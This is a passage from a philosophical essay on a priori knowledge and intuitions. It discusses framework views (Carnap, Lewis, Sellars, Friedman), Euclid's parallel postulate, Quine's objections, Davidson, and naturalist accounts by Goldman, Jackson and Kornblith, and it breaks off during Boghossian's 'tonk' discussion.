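On Carnap's view, "Five is a number" seems necessary because it follows from the rules for number words. Someone with the intuition that numbers *really* exist has either noticed this trivial consequence or is considering a question without a clear meaning. But Bealer would offer intuitions as the evidence that Carnap says is missing. Carnap calls it dubious psychology to suppose that rational intuition presents us with abstract things, but he doesn't argue for this. He would also need to show that a question has no answer if the two sides cannot agree on the evidence.

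It is not even clear what a framework is. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a framework is just a natural language, such as English. If so, choosing a framework means choosing what we mean by our words, and the example of Pluto suggests that this choice cannot explain why what we then say is true.

### Sellars and Friedman on changing frameworks

Wilfrid Sellars accepted Lewis's view that a priori principles belong to competing frameworks, but denied that they are all analytic in the ordinary sense. O'Shea (2018) explains Sellars's alternative in *The Analytic Pragmatist Conception of the A Priori*. Someone who understands the word "rain" will infer from "It's raining" that the streets will be wet. This inference is not one of formal logic, but Sellars thinks that being willing to make such inferences is part of understanding the word. He calls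 the rules behind them material rules of inference, and these rules also differ between scientific theories. In Newton's physics a rod's length does not depend on its speed, while in Einstein's it does. A Newtonian who found it inconceivable that motion could shorten a rod would have been expressing a rule of his framework.

Lewis thought that when scientists change frameworks, they replace the old a priori truths without contradicting them. Sellars thought that Newton's framework was strictly false, though approximately true by the standards of Einstein's. Sellars's view better explains why the change was progress.

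Sellars's view also challenges BonJour. Sellars argues that we cannot choose our rules by first inspecting properties and their connections, because anyone who apprehends a property is already using a framework. If that is right, the woman who compares redness with greenness already has the rule that excludes their combination. BonJour could reply that we need concepts to think about colours, just as we need eyes to see tomatoes, but that colours no more depend on our concepts than tomatoes depend on our eyes.

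Michael Friedman gives the most detailed account of how such principles change. He builds on a distinction that the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1920 between two claims that Kant had combined: that a priori principles are certain for all time, and that they help to make empirical knowledge possible (Mormann, 2010, *Toward a Theory of the Pragmatic A Priori*). Friedman keeps only the second. In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), he argues that Newton's law of gravitation depends on other principles for its meaning. The law describes how bodies accelerate, so nobody could state it without the mathematics of changing quantities, or test it without the laws of motion, which determine what counts as acceleration. The mathematics and the laws of motion are therefore a priori *relative to* Newton's physics. In Einstein's theory of gravity, this role belongs to the mathematics of curved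 spaces and the principle that freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths.

Friedman's account explains why a principle could seem necessary to every competent physicist of one period and be abandoned in the next. But explaining the role these principles play in testing other claims gives no reason to think that they are true.

### Euclid's parallel postulate

The best historical test of these ideas is Euclid's fifth postulate. According to this postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines will meet on that side if extended far enough. Given Euclid's other axioms, this is equivalent to the claim that through any point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line, and to the claim that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

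Euclid's parallel postulate seems necessarily true but is less obvious than his other axioms, and mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to prove it from them. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived many strange theorems and then rejected the assumption as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently published a geometry in which the postulate is false. In their geometry, a line has many parallels through any point not on it, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

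In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. One way to prove it uses an ordinary circle:

1. Let "point" mean a point inside the circle, and let "line" mean a chord without its endpoints.
2. With suitable definitions of distance and angle, Euclid's other axioms are all true of these points and lines.
3. Through a point that is not on a given chord, we can draw many chords that do not meet it inside the circle. So the parallel postulate is false of them.
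4. Any contradiction in the new geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's own geometry of the circle.

Bernhard Riemann had meanwhile described spaces whose curvature varies from place to place. Einstein used Riemann's mathematics in his 1915 theory of gravity. According to this theory, the angles of a large triangle of light rays around the sun do not add up to exactly 180 degrees. The theory explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and in 1919 astronomers confirmed its prediction of how much the sun bends starlight.

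On the framework reading, the postulate seemed necessary because it was part of the only scheme people had for describing space. Physicists dropped it when another scheme gave them a better theory, but Lewis emphasises that no experiment could force them to. A determined defender of Euclid could always blame measurement errors or an undiscovered law, such as a force that bends light and distorts measuring rods. He would be unreasonable only because his physics would be much more complicated. Mormann reports that Lewis regarded traditional views of the a priori as the "historical shadow of Euclidean geometry", which had misled people into thinking that only one set of a priori principles was possible.

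Rationalists can read the same history differently. We still know a priori that a line in a *flat* plane has exactly one parallel through a given point. People went wrong in assuming that physical space is flat, when they needed experience to find out whether it is. BonJour allows that apparent insights, like Saccheri's, can be mistaken. Mathematicians corrected Saccheri's mistake by reasoning, and following Beltrami's proof requires seeing that a contradiction in one geometry would carry over to the other. Bealer would add that it now seems possible for space to be curved, so better-informed thinkers have better intuitions.

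The rationalist reading relies on hindsight. In 1750 hardly anyone distinguished geometry from the study of physical space, and examining the intuition that space must be Euclidean would not have shown which part of it to trust. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use intuition to establish what the physical world must be like.

But the framework reading also leaves something out. That the parallel postulate is independent of the other axioms is a necessary truth, and mathematicians discovered it rather than decided it. If a straight line is the shortest path between two points, it is also natural to say that Euclid's claim was always false of our space. Lewis has to deny this, since he thinks the old and new principles do not conflict.

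The episode therefore refutes the idea that what seems necessary to nearly everyone must be true. It also gives some support to Lewis's account of the fundamental principles of physics. It is much weaker evidence about the red-green claim, because nobody has produced a rival theory of colour as well developed as Lobachevsky's geometry. The closest is Harman's example of an object that changes colour with the viewing angle, which only requires wording the claim more carefully.

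### Quine's regress

Lewis's student W. V. Quine raised two problems for the view that logic is conventional. *Truth by Convention* (Quine 1936) begins with definitions, which let us replace one expression with another. A definition can therefore turn one truth into another, but only if we already have a truth to start from. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy* quotes his conclusion that definitions serve "only for transforming truths, not for founding them". A conventionalist therefore has to declare some sentences true outright. Because there are infinitely many truths of logic, she cannot do this one by one and has to adopt general conventions.

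Suppose that one of these is that whenever a sentence is true, and a conditional leading from it to a second sentence is true, the second sentence is to be true as well. To apply this to "It is snowing" and "If it is snowing, school is closed", she has to reason as follows:

1. Any two sentences related in this way make a third one true.
2. These two sentences are related in this way to "School is closed".
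3. So "School is closed" is to be true.

This argument itself uses logic. She has to apply a general statement to a particular case and then draw the conclusion of a conditional, and the convention was supposed to establish steps of this kind. If she appeals to the convention again to justify this step, she needs another inference of the same kind, and so on. Boghossian's objection to BonJour has the same structure, with an insight in place of the convention.

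Quine considers the reply that people adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, just as they speak before anyone writes a grammar. He grants that this fits what we do but doubts that it explains anything. If people agree that "Cambridge" will mean the one in England unless someone says otherwise, we can see how their agreement affects what they say. But if they could not have stated a convention before adopting it, calling their behaviour conventional may add nothing to the observation that they firmly accept certain sentences.

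Jared Warren defends the reply in *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention*, arguing that the regress refutes only explicit conventions and that implicit ones can still be explanatory. He is right about the regress, since people can infer in a certain way without needing a premise that they should. It is harder to see how the practice could make its conclusions true. A community could habitually infer "P" from "If P then Q" and "Q", and its members might find such inferences compelling. They would still often infer falsehoods from truths, unless their words meant something different from ours.

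### No sharp line between framework and fact

Quine's other objection is that conventions are too easy to adopt. We could declare "Nothing is later than itself" true by convention, then do the same for the principles about mass and energy, and continue until we had covered much of physics. We could also revise these conventions whenever observations made that convenient. So the fact that we could treat logic as conventional does not distinguish it from physics. Quine thinks the difference is that we are much less willing to give up logic.

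In 1951 he developed this into a general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in two steps. A hypothesis makes predictions about experience only when combined with background assumptions, so when a prediction fails, we can keep the hypothesis and give up an assumption. We also need logic to derive the prediction, so in principle we could revise the logic instead. We can therefore hold any statement true whatever happens, and no statement is immune to revision. If so, Lewis's phrase "no matter what" does not pick out a special class of truths.

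Lewis had already conceded in 1923 that logic and the principles of relativity differ only in degree, but he still distinguished both from ordinary generalisations, which experience can prove false. He can reply to Quine that a failed prediction does not count equally against everything we used to derive it. If someone's cake fails to rise, she has reason to suspect the baking powder but not arithmetic. That seems correct, but Quine can explain it by saying that arithmetic has succeeded in so many other cases. To show that arithmetic has a different kind of support, Lewis would need an account of how we know a priori truths, and he offers only the claim that we can examine our own meanings.

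Friedman has a stronger reply. The law of gravitation would have no testable content without the laws of motion, but they would have content without it, so the laws of motion are not just more firmly accepted. Quine's picture of beliefs as more or less central leaves out this one-way dependence. The dependence shows that the laws play different roles within the theory, but not that the laws of motion are stipulations or that experience cannot count against them.

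Quine's argument therefore does more damage to Lewis's version of the framework view than to the view as a whole. If we cannot separate our rules from our beliefs, an intuition of necessity may express a deeply held belief about the world, as it does on the tacit-theory version. Centuries of experience may support such a belief, but that support would not be a priori, so it doesn't help rationalists.

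### Davidson on wholly different schemes

If frameworks are optional, there might be people whose framework has nothing in common with ours. Donald Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that this makes no sense. He assumes that we could not translate the languages of people with different schemes into our own, and then asks what would show that they had a language at all.

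A defender of alien conceptual schemes might say that the aliens' language organises the same world or the same experience differently. Davidson replies that we can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it. If two schemes organise the same things, their users can both pick out those things, so they have many concepts in common. The defender might instead say that the alien scheme *fits* experience. But sentences that fit all possible experience are just true sentences, and Davidson thinks we do not understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translating them.

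He also denies that we could clearly identify partial differences. To interpret a stranger, we have to assume that most of her beliefs are true by our own standards. When she then says something odd, we can attribute it to either a different concept or a different opinion, and the evidence may not settle which.

The argument that conceptual frameworks can't differ totally is persuasive, but Lewis doesn't need them to. He himself thought that a word for something we couldn't conceive of would be a nonsense syllable. Wagner quotes a comparison that Nelson Goodman, another of Lewis's students, used to explain Lewis's view. A poet who sorts his mail into bills, rejection slips, love letters and "Miscellaneous" can file anything that arrives. Someone else could sort the same mail by date. Both systems presuppose letters, as Davidson would point out, but the poet still had a choice between them.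 Physicists who learn Einstein's theory can likewise explain to each other what Newton meant by "length".

Davidson's point about partial difference is more troublesome, because it repeats Quine's objection for particular cases. Suppose someone hears Gettier's story and sincerely says that Smith *knows* his conclusion about the ten coins. A follower of Lewis wants to say she classifies by a different rule, while Bealer could say she may be mistaken about knowledge. If Davidson is right, her behaviour might fit both descriptions equally well. His argument also suggests that anyone we could interpret would share many of our basic intuitions. That agreement would be a condition of our understanding them, so it would not be independent evidence that the intuitions are true.

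### Choosing between frameworks

Lewis and Carnap both say that we choose frameworks on pragmatic grounds, such as simplicity and fruitfulness. If Bealer is right that people need intuitions to weigh theories, and they also need them to weigh frameworks, then the framework view depends on the source of evidence it was meant to replace.

Lewis can partly avoid this, because he insists that a framework's simplicity does not make it true or even probable. Someone choosing a framework therefore needs to know what she wants, as the poet did when he labelled his folders, but she does not need evidence that simple frameworks are true. According to Carnap, whether a framework serves her purposes is then a factual question, which she can answer partly by trying it out.

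But she also has to work out what each framework implies. A physicist who compares Newton's theory with Einstein's must calculate the orbit each predicts for Mercury. What a theory implies cannot be a matter of convenience, or she could make any theory succeed by deciding that it implied the right orbit. The same is true of a choice between logics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a pragmatic decision about which logic to adopt presumably relies on some logical assumptions.

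A pragmatist may answer that the physicist can start with the logic she has and revise it later if it causes trouble. This explains how she can choose a framework without first finding a neutral logic, but not why she is justified in believing the result of her calculation now. Frameworks cannot fully explain this, because she needs the calculation to choose one. She might be justified because she sees that each step follows, as BonJour thinks, but Boghossian's blind reasoner could do the same calculation without intuiting that the steps are valid. So her choice depends on a way of reasoning that she did not choose on pragmatic grounds, but it need not depend on rational intuition.

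## Concepts and tacit theories in the mind

Some defenders of the framework view draw on psychology and don't share C. I. Lewis's view that we choose our frameworks. Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust argue that a person's intuitions are evidence about a concept in her own mind. Hilary Kornblith thinks intuitions express a person's existing beliefs about the subject, which come from experience and may be false. Goldman and Pust therefore think philosophers should study the concept of knowledge, while Kornblith thinks they should study knowledge itself.

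### What intuitions could reliably indicate

Goldman and Pust begin with a condition on evidence. A type of mental state is a basic source of evidence only if states of that type reliably indicate that their contents are true. Vision meets this condition. People in good light usually seem to see a cup only when there is one, because light from the cup causes the experience. The argument about intuitions then runs as follows:

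1. Intuitions about cases are a basic source of evidence only if they reliably indicate the truth about their subject matter.
2. If their subject matter is the thinker's own concept, we can explain why they are reliable, because the concept helps to produce them.
3. If their subject matter is universals, natural kinds or anything else outside the mind, we have no explanation that is nearly as good.
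4. So the best way to account for intuitions as a basic source of evidence is to take them to be about the thinker's concepts.

A concept here is a psychological structure that a person uses to classify things. Suppose a woman's concept of a chair requires a back. If someone asks her whether a backless bar stool is a chair, it will probably seem to her that it isn't. With a different concept she would probably have had a different intuition, so her answer is good evidence of what her concept contains.

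It is harder to give a similar explanation for things outside the mind. If knowledge is a universal, it doesn't cause anyone's intuitions. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux add that merely possible situations cannot cause them either, and that it is hard to imagine a reliable mechanism for moral facts or the persistence of objects through time. Natural kinds such as gold do affect us, but people could recognise gold for thousands of years without knowing anything about its atomic structure, so their intuitions were a poor guide to what gold is.

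Bealer would reject step 3, since he explains the reliability of intuition by what it takes to possess a concept fully. Goldman and Pust have the advantage that their explanation applies to ordinary people and not just to ideal thinkers. (Rationalists also deny that we should distrust a source because we cannot explain its reliability, an assumption behind the debunking arguments of Goldman and Harman.)

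Step 4 has a separate problem, which is that a reader's intuition that Smith doesn't know is about Smith, not about her own concept of knowledge. The philosopher Mark Fedyk makes this point in a 2009 paper that is also called *Philosophical intuitions*. According to Fedyk, an intuition is a response to the features of a case, and the concept is what the person applies to the case. Goldman and Pust can say that the intuition reliably indicates a closely related truth, that her concept of knowledge doesn't cover Smith. But that treats her intuition the way a doctor treats a patient's report that the room is spinning, as evidence about the patient and not about the room.

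### Concepts that depend on intuitions

Goldman developed the proposal further in 2007. According to Neta, in *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology*, he now held that a person's concept is partly made what it is by the intuitions she has under normal circumstances. Someone who never had the intuition that people like Smith lack knowledge would have a different concept, even if she used the same word. These intuitions are reliable about the concept because they also help determine which cases it covers.

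This defence applies only to intuitions about whether a concept covers a case. People may have intuitions about how NATO would respond if Russia fired a missile into Poland, but those intuitions don't determine what any concept covers. Neta also excludes concepts of natural kinds. Intuitions about whether some imagined liquid is water can be credible, but only because people have learned from experience what water is.

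We learn very little from the claim that intuitions are reliable in normal circumstances until someone describes those circumstances without appealing to the intuitions' value as evidence. Inattention, misunderstanding and the wish to save a favourite theory all make circumstances abnormal, but beyond that Neta says only that normal circumstances are whichever ones give an intuition its value as evidence. Another difficulty, which also arose for Bealer's woman with the word "multigon", is that the opposite intuition would have been just as correct.

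Goldman has since qualified his position. In a review of Kornblith's collected papers, *A Naturalistic Epistemology*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he says it is out of date to describe him, without qualification, as taking philosophical analysis to be about mental concepts.

### Jackson's shared folk theory

The philosopher Frank Jackson looks for something that people share, because a philosopher who studied only her own concept of free will would have little to tell others. Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, quote him as saying that his intuitions about possible cases "reveal my theory of free action". Where his intuitions coincide with those of ordinary people, he thinks they reveal the folk theory, the largely unspoken theory that guides how people use the word "free".

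Suppose someone wants to know whether anybody acts freely if everything that happens is physical. Following Jackson's method, she considers different cases, such as a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint and a woman who orders tea because she likes it. She notes which actions strike people as free and looks for a pattern. Then she asks whether the physical facts ensure that some actions fit it. She can learn from intuitions what would count as a free action, but not whether there are any. Jackson thinks she must begin with the folk theory because otherwise she may give "free" a new meaning and fail to answer the question people were asking.

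Jackson argues that our classifications must follow a pattern, since we don't classify things at random or by a miracle. Stephen Stich and Jonathan Weinberg agree, but they doubt that the pattern has to come from a theory. Some psychologists think that people classify a new case by unconsciously comparing it with stored examples. On one version of this account, recent experiences affect which examples a person uses. Someone who has just been thinking about lucky guesses might deny that Smith knows, but on another day she might compare him with a well-informed witness and say that he does. A set of examples isn't true or false, and nothing follows from it, so it isn't much like a theory. Stich has suggested that many moral intuitions work this way, which would explain why people use parables to teach morality.

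Kornblith bases a related objection on psychologists' finding that people regard robins as more typical birds than penguins, though they know both are birds. He thinks this fits badly with the search for individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. Goldman replies in his review that different properties could have different weights in a concept, and that psychologists discovered these effects by asking people for intuitive classifications. That is a good defence of using intuitions to study concepts, but the concepts those intuitions reveal may be too untidy to state in the form "knowledge is justified true belief plus something else".

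Stich and Weinberg also question whether Jackson's own intuitions are typical. He regards presenting Gettier's case to a class as a bit of fieldwork. But the students chose to study philosophy, their teacher has a view about the right answer, and a show of hands discourages dissent.

In *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, Laurence and Margolis reject Jackson's claim that conceptual analysis helps explain how people classify things and communicate. But they think the intuitions he relies on may have a significant role in philosophy.

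### The rock collector

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) denies that philosophers should study concepts. On his view, ethics is about the right and the good, and epistemology is about knowledge, so philosophers who study our concept of knowledge instead have changed the subject.

He compares a philosopher to a rock collector who gathers pieces of an interesting kind of stone. The pieces obviously seem to belong together, although she can't say what makes them the same. When she examines them, she may find an underlying structure that explains their colour and hardness. She may also have to discard a few pieces she was sure about, or discover that the stones have nothing important in common.

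Intuitions about cases correspond to the collector's first sorting. Kornblith emphasises that even a beginner brings beliefs to this task. She may pay attention to hardness and ignore size because she already assumes that a stone's size has no bearing on its kind. She doesn't consciously reason from this assumption, so her judgement feels immediate. Other beginners may agree with her because they share the assumption. Kornblith thinks background beliefs influence our verdict about Smith in the same way, even though we can't find them by introspection.

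The first sorting has some value, since a collector who couldn't pick out any of the right stones would never get started. But once she has a good theory, her untrained reactions count for very little. Kornblith wants philosophers to make the same transition, from intuitions to empirical research. He expects philosophers to keep having intuitions, because new theories bring new ones. For example, some bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that align the bacteria with the earth's magnetic field, which leads them to water with little oxygen. Philosophers who ask whether magnetosomes represent the magnetic field or the lack of oxygen still rely on intuitions, but on ones shaped by biology.

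Kornblith's historical example is Descartes, who thought knowledge requires certainty because he believed lasting science needed an absolute guarantee. Science has succeeded without one, and hardly anyone now finds it intuitive that knowledge requires certainty. Kornblith concludes that experience has indirectly justified our present view. Someone who agrees with Goldman might say instead that the word "knowledge" has come to express a different concept. As with Davidson's interpreter, it is hard to see what evidence would decide between these descriptions.

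The rock comparison explains less well why some claims seem necessary. Kornblith suggests that philosophical verdicts look a priori because people widely agree about them and because the cases are hypothetical. But people agree just as widely about physical intuitions, such as Bealer's about the house, and those don't seem necessary. So Kornblith needs a further explanation of why it seems that nothing could be red and green all over.

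### Real cases and imagined ones

Goldman argues in *Philosophical intuitions* that Kornblith's comparison doesn't fit what philosophers do, because they give imagined cases as much weight as real ones. Scientists spend much time and money examining real things, which would be pointless if imagining them worked just as well. Goldman concludes that philosophers must be studying something different from what scientists study, unless they are grossly deluded or have found a magical shortcut. Concepts would be a suitable subject, because a person can find out how she would classify a stone without having the stone.

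Kornblith can accept this description and say that philosophers should change what they do. He thinks we fail to imagine many possibilities that research later uncovers, and that we also imagine cases that don't matter. For example, we can imagine a stone with a combination of colour and hardness that the laws of nature rule out, but a collector doesn't need to classify it.

This doesn't help him with Gettier's case, in which nothing is impossible or even very strange, since company presidents do change their minds and job applicants do carry coins. We could hire actors and stage the whole episode, but we would still have to judge whether the real Smith knew. So Goldman is right that observation couldn't replace the intuition here, but it doesn't follow that the intuition is about a concept. BonJour would also expect imagined cases to be as good as real ones, because he thinks we can grasp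 properties themselves by reflection. Goldman would call that a magical shortcut, but to rule it out he needs the earlier argument about reliability.

Goldman's review raises a further difficulty about how Kornblith's research could begin. If we set out to observe knowledge, we might observe true beliefs, justified beliefs, true beliefs produced by a reliable process, or states that correspond to other theories philosophers have proposed since Gettier. Goldman thinks we can choose among them only by asking which states intuitively count as knowing. Kornblith can reply that his collector also begins with intuitively obvious samples. But obvious samples of knowledge are also samples of true belief, just as every piece of gold is a piece of metal, so the collector also needs to know what to leave out.

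Kornblith thinks science can settle this. Biologists who study the piping plover, a small shorebird that leads predators away from its nest by pretending to be injured, explain its behaviour partly by what it knows. He infers that knowledge is reliably produced true belief, because that is what such explanations require. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), another handout from the Harvard seminar, objects that he barely argues for this requirement, and that his few arguments seem to be armchair ones. Also, if the explanation needs only that plovers have reliably produced true beliefs, it works equally well whether or not we call those beliefs knowledge.

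### Trained intuitions

If intuitions express background beliefs, people who know more about a subject should have better intuitions about it. Fedyk uses the example of hadrons, which are particles made of quarks bound together by the strong nuclear force. He knows little more about them than this, and says he might have the intuition that a certain baryon isn't a hadron. That intuition would be false, since all baryons, including protons and neutrons, are hadrons. It would be evidence about his concept of a hadron, but not about hadrons. A physicist's intuitions would be evidence about both, because her training has given her a concept that fits the particles.

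Fedyk finds the same pattern in the philosophy of biology. The herb *Galeopsis tetrahit* arose as a hybrid of two other species. Suppose all living plants of this species died and the same two species then produced the hybrid again in the same place. Kristin Guyot judged that this would resurrect *Galeopsis tetrahit*. In his view, her argument depends on whether other people trained in evolutionary theory share the intuition, not on what anyone else thinks.

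He believes that philosophers can become experts on ordinary notions too. In building a theory of knowledge, they may refine the everyday idea of justified belief until it explains more. Their intuitions would then deserve more weight than other people's. But being a recognised expert is not enough. Philosophers supposedly know a lot about social justice, yet most of them are familiar mainly with tenure contracts, which guarantee a permanent job. Their intuitions about what makes an employment contract fair may therefore be unreliable.

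Fedyk is optimistic that epistemology has been successful enough for its experts to deserve trust. But theories of knowledge have mostly had to fit intuitions about knowledge, whereas a theory of hadrons has to fit experimental results. If we trust philosophers' intuitions because their theories succeed, that success can't consist in agreement with the same intuitions. If training does make someone's intuitions reliable, it does so through experience. A physicist may see at once that a baryon is a hadron, but her justification for believing it is empirical. So Fedyk shows how intuitions could be evidence about the world without being a source of a priori justification.

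### Whether mentalism changes the subject

Chemists didn't have to analyse the ordinary concept of an acid before investigating acids, and Kornblith sees no reason why epistemologists should treat ordinary notions with more respect. Goldman has answered that we need to describe our ordinary notions to know what to criticise. Kornblith replies that chemists managed without such a description.

Jackson thinks Kornblith risks changing the subject. He thinks that what we are talking about depends on the most central parts of our folk theory, so a philosopher who gives those up is talking about something else. Kornblith appeals to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. On this theory, a word such as "gold" refers to a certain kind because people have had contact with samples of it, and the word can keep referring to that kind when their beliefs change. For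 example, people who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales.

A mentalist can also deny that she has stopped talking about knowledge. She finds that her concept of knowledge doesn't cover Smith, adds the seemingly trivial premise that Smith knows only if her concept covers him, and concludes that he doesn't know. That conclusion is about Smith. Whether this reply works depends on whether her tendency to classify cases in a certain way determines what her concept covers. For the concept of a weekend, it is hard to see what else could, apart from other people's similar tendencies. For the concept of water, it doesn't, if Putnam is right. Before anyone knew chemistry, people would have called XYZ water, and they would have been wrong. So the complaint that mentalism changes the subject is justified about water but not about weekends, and whether it is justified about knowledge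 depends on which of the two knowledge resembles.

Kornblith can't answer this question just by citing the causal theory, because philosophers accept that theory largely on the basis of their intuitions about cases like XYZ. Jackson could say that these intuitions reveal part of our folk theory, that water is whatever the liquid in our lakes is made of. It is much less clear that our folk theory leaves the nature of knowledge for scientists to discover in this way. Suppose biologists found that the state that best explains animal behaviour includes lucky guesses. We might conclude that lucky guessers have knowledge, but we might also conclude that animal behaviour doesn't depend on knowledge.

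Mentalism is least convincing when philosophers ask what exists or what is possible. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux point out that someone who can't decide whether a situation is possible usually understands the concept of possibility. A believer and an atheist may share a concept of God. Many philosophers also find it intuitive that certain colours exclude each other without regarding this as a truth about concepts. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux agree with Goldman that we can't explain how intuitions would reliably indicate such facts. But they think philosophers are trying to discover these facts, so they conclude that intuitions aren't evidence for them.

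### Whether the dispute is only about words

Suppose Ann thinks that Smith knows and Ben thinks that he doesn't. Further questions show that they each classify cases consistently, but use different concepts. According to Goldman and Pust, each has evidence about their own concept, and the evidence doesn't conflict.

Some disagreements are like this. After a coin lands heads, people sometimes say they knew it would, meaning only that they felt sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that experimenters have used a question about coin-flipping to exclude from their studies people who use "know" in this sense.

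We can test whether a dispute is verbal by giving the two sides different words. If Ann says that Smith "knows-A" and Ben says that he doesn't "know-B", each can accept what the other says, and they may have nothing left to argue about. But if they disagree about whether the surgeon may take the healthy visitor's organs, two new words for "wrong" wouldn't help the surgeon decide whether to operate. Even if Ann and Ben have different concepts, they still disagree about what he should do, and evidence about their concepts won't settle that.

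Jackson could say that Ann and Ben are both trying to use a word that belongs to their community, so one of them may be wrong about what it covers. This reply fails if the community is divided. Kornblith has a better answer if there is a natural kind to be found. Two prospectors may have different ideas about gold, but a chemist can show which of them is right about a nugget. Kornblith also thinks a person whose intuitions nobody else shares should normally suspect she has made a mistake.

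### Gold, justice and validity

Kornblith follows the American philosopher Richard Boyd in taking a natural kind to be a cluster of properties that support each other when conditions change. For example, a living animal's body keeps its temperature and the salt level of its blood within certain limits. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* examines whether the properties of being a belief, being true and being reliably produced support each other in this way. They don't seem to, since if someone moves your car while you are asleep, you can still believe it is where you parked it even though that is no longer true.

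Goldman doubts that justified belief, rationality and explanation are natural kinds, and asks whether Kornblith would have epistemologists say nothing about them. He also points out that we could analyse what it is to be a unicorn although there are none to examine. Philosophers don't need a theory of unicorns, but they do want a theory of justice, even though there may never have been a fully just society to examine.

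In one respect, Kornblith's approach suits justice better than Goldman's does. Many people in slave-owning societies found slavery just, even when they thought about it calmly. If such intuitions determined what their concept covered, "slavery is just" was true as they meant it. Kornblith can say that they were wrong about justice, much as people have been wrong about acids. But he has to explain how their word referred to justice when they applied it to slavery. Gold's atomic structure explains why samples of it are yellow and easy to shape, and therefore why people grouped them together. Some philosophers argue that injustice has effects too, such as revolts. Still, the arrangements that slave owners called just may have had little in common except that they suited slave owners. Someone who examined those arrangements as a collector examines her stones might conclude that "just" referred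 to whatever suited slave owners.

Validity is even harder to explain on Kornblith's view. An argument is valid if its form guarantees that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Given the laws of nature, the argument "This bar is solid gold, so it will sink in water" never has a true premise and a false conclusion. But it isn't valid, because we can describe a gold bar that floats without contradicting ourselves. If we followed Kornblith's advice and ignored cases that the laws of nature rule out, we would lose this counterexample. He could reply that people need reliable rules of inference, not valid ones, and he does say that a priori standards are irrelevant to how we should reason. That is plausible for everyday reasoning about gold. But a scientist who tests a theory has to work out what it implies, so she needs to distinguish its logical consequences from claims that merely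 tend to be true when the theory is.

Mentalism doesn't explain validity any better. If an intuition showed only that our concept of validity covers *modus ponens*, we would still want to know whether inferences of that form can have true premises and a false conclusion.

### What the verdict about Smith is evidence of

Suppose a reader has the intuition that Smith doesn't know. According to Goldman and Pust, this is evidence that the concept she calls "knowledge" doesn't cover someone in his position, but it is not by itself evidence about anyone else's concept. To conclude that Smith lacks knowledge, she must also assume that how she classifies cases determines what her concept covers.

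Suppose a person has the intuition that someone with a justified true belief lacks knowledge. According to Jackson, her intuition is evidence about her own theory of knowledge, and also about the folk theory if she is typical. It counts against the claim that knowledge *is* justified true belief only if the folk theory determines what "knowledge" refers to.

According to Kornblith, a person's intuition about Smith's case is evidence that her background beliefs distinguish it from obvious examples of knowledge. If those beliefs are mostly true, the intuition is also some evidence about knowledge itself. But its support comes from whatever supports the background beliefs, and a good enough theory could overrule the intuition.

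Smith trusted the president of the company, counted some coins and made a valid deduction. These are normally reliable ways to form beliefs, and the resulting belief is true. So if knowledge is reliably produced true belief, as Kornblith holds, Smith seems to know. The handout objects that Kornblith moves too quickly from beliefs that aren't true merely by accident to beliefs that are reliably produced. Smith's belief shows why this matters, since it seems to be both reliably produced and true by accident. Kornblith could revise his account to exclude Smith, but if he did so because of the intuition that Smith doesn't know, he would be using the method of cases. He could also say that Smith does know and the intuition is wrong, but he would need evidence for this, and research on plovers seems unlikely to provide it.

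## Understanding a concept as a ground for belief

Goldman and Pust can explain why a reader's intuition about Smith fits her concept of knowledge, but not why she should believe that Smith lacks knowledge. Her concept could give her a reason to believe this if understanding a claim were sometimes enough to justify believing it. Intuitions could then come from our concepts, as the framework view holds, and still support beliefs about knowledge or colours, as the source view holds. Boghossian has defended a version of this proposal since the 1990s, and Williamson has been its most persistent critic.

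### Two ways understanding could justify a belief

A claim is *epistemically analytic* if a person can be justified in believing it merely by understanding it. This is separate from what makes the claim true, so someone can agree with Quine that conventions don't make anything true and still hold that anyone who understands "All squares have four sides" thereby has a reason to believe it.

Boghossian distinguishes two ways that understanding a concept could be a ground for belief. On a *Basis* account, a person's understanding gives her grounds for the belief, as when she works out from the definition of a quadrilateral that it has four angles. On a *Constitutive* account, being disposed to accept the claim is part of understanding it. For example, someone with no tendency to infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" arguably doesn't have the concept *and*.

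He thinks the two accounts can't both explain the same belief. If understanding a claim partly consists in being disposed to accept it, then offering that understanding as a ground for belief means offering one's own disposition, and being disposed to believe something is not usually a reason to believe it. A Constitutive account therefore needs a further principle to explain why these particular dispositions entitle people to their beliefs.

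### Why we might be entitled to use "if"

Boghossian first looked for such a principle to explain blind reasoning. Neither the man who infers that Argerich is playing nor the woman who jumps to an instance of Fermat's Last Theorem has checked that the inference is valid, but only his justifies its conclusion. In outline, Boghossian's explanation was this:

1. Nobody has the concept *if* unless she is disposed to infer Q from P and "if P then Q".
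2. Without that concept, she could not even consider whether such inferences are any good.
3. So she could not have checked modus ponens before she began to use it, and we can't blame her for not doing so.
4. So she is entitled to use it without checking.

The woman who jumps to Fermat's conclusion doesn't have this excuse, because she could understand everything the theorem mentions about powers and whole numbers without being disposed to make her inference.

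### "Tonk" and "boche"

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. From any sentence P, you may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q" you may infer Q. So from "Snow is white" you may infer "Snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that, that the moon is made of cheese. If having a concept always entitled people to follow its rules, anyone with the concept *tonk* would be entitled to believe anything.

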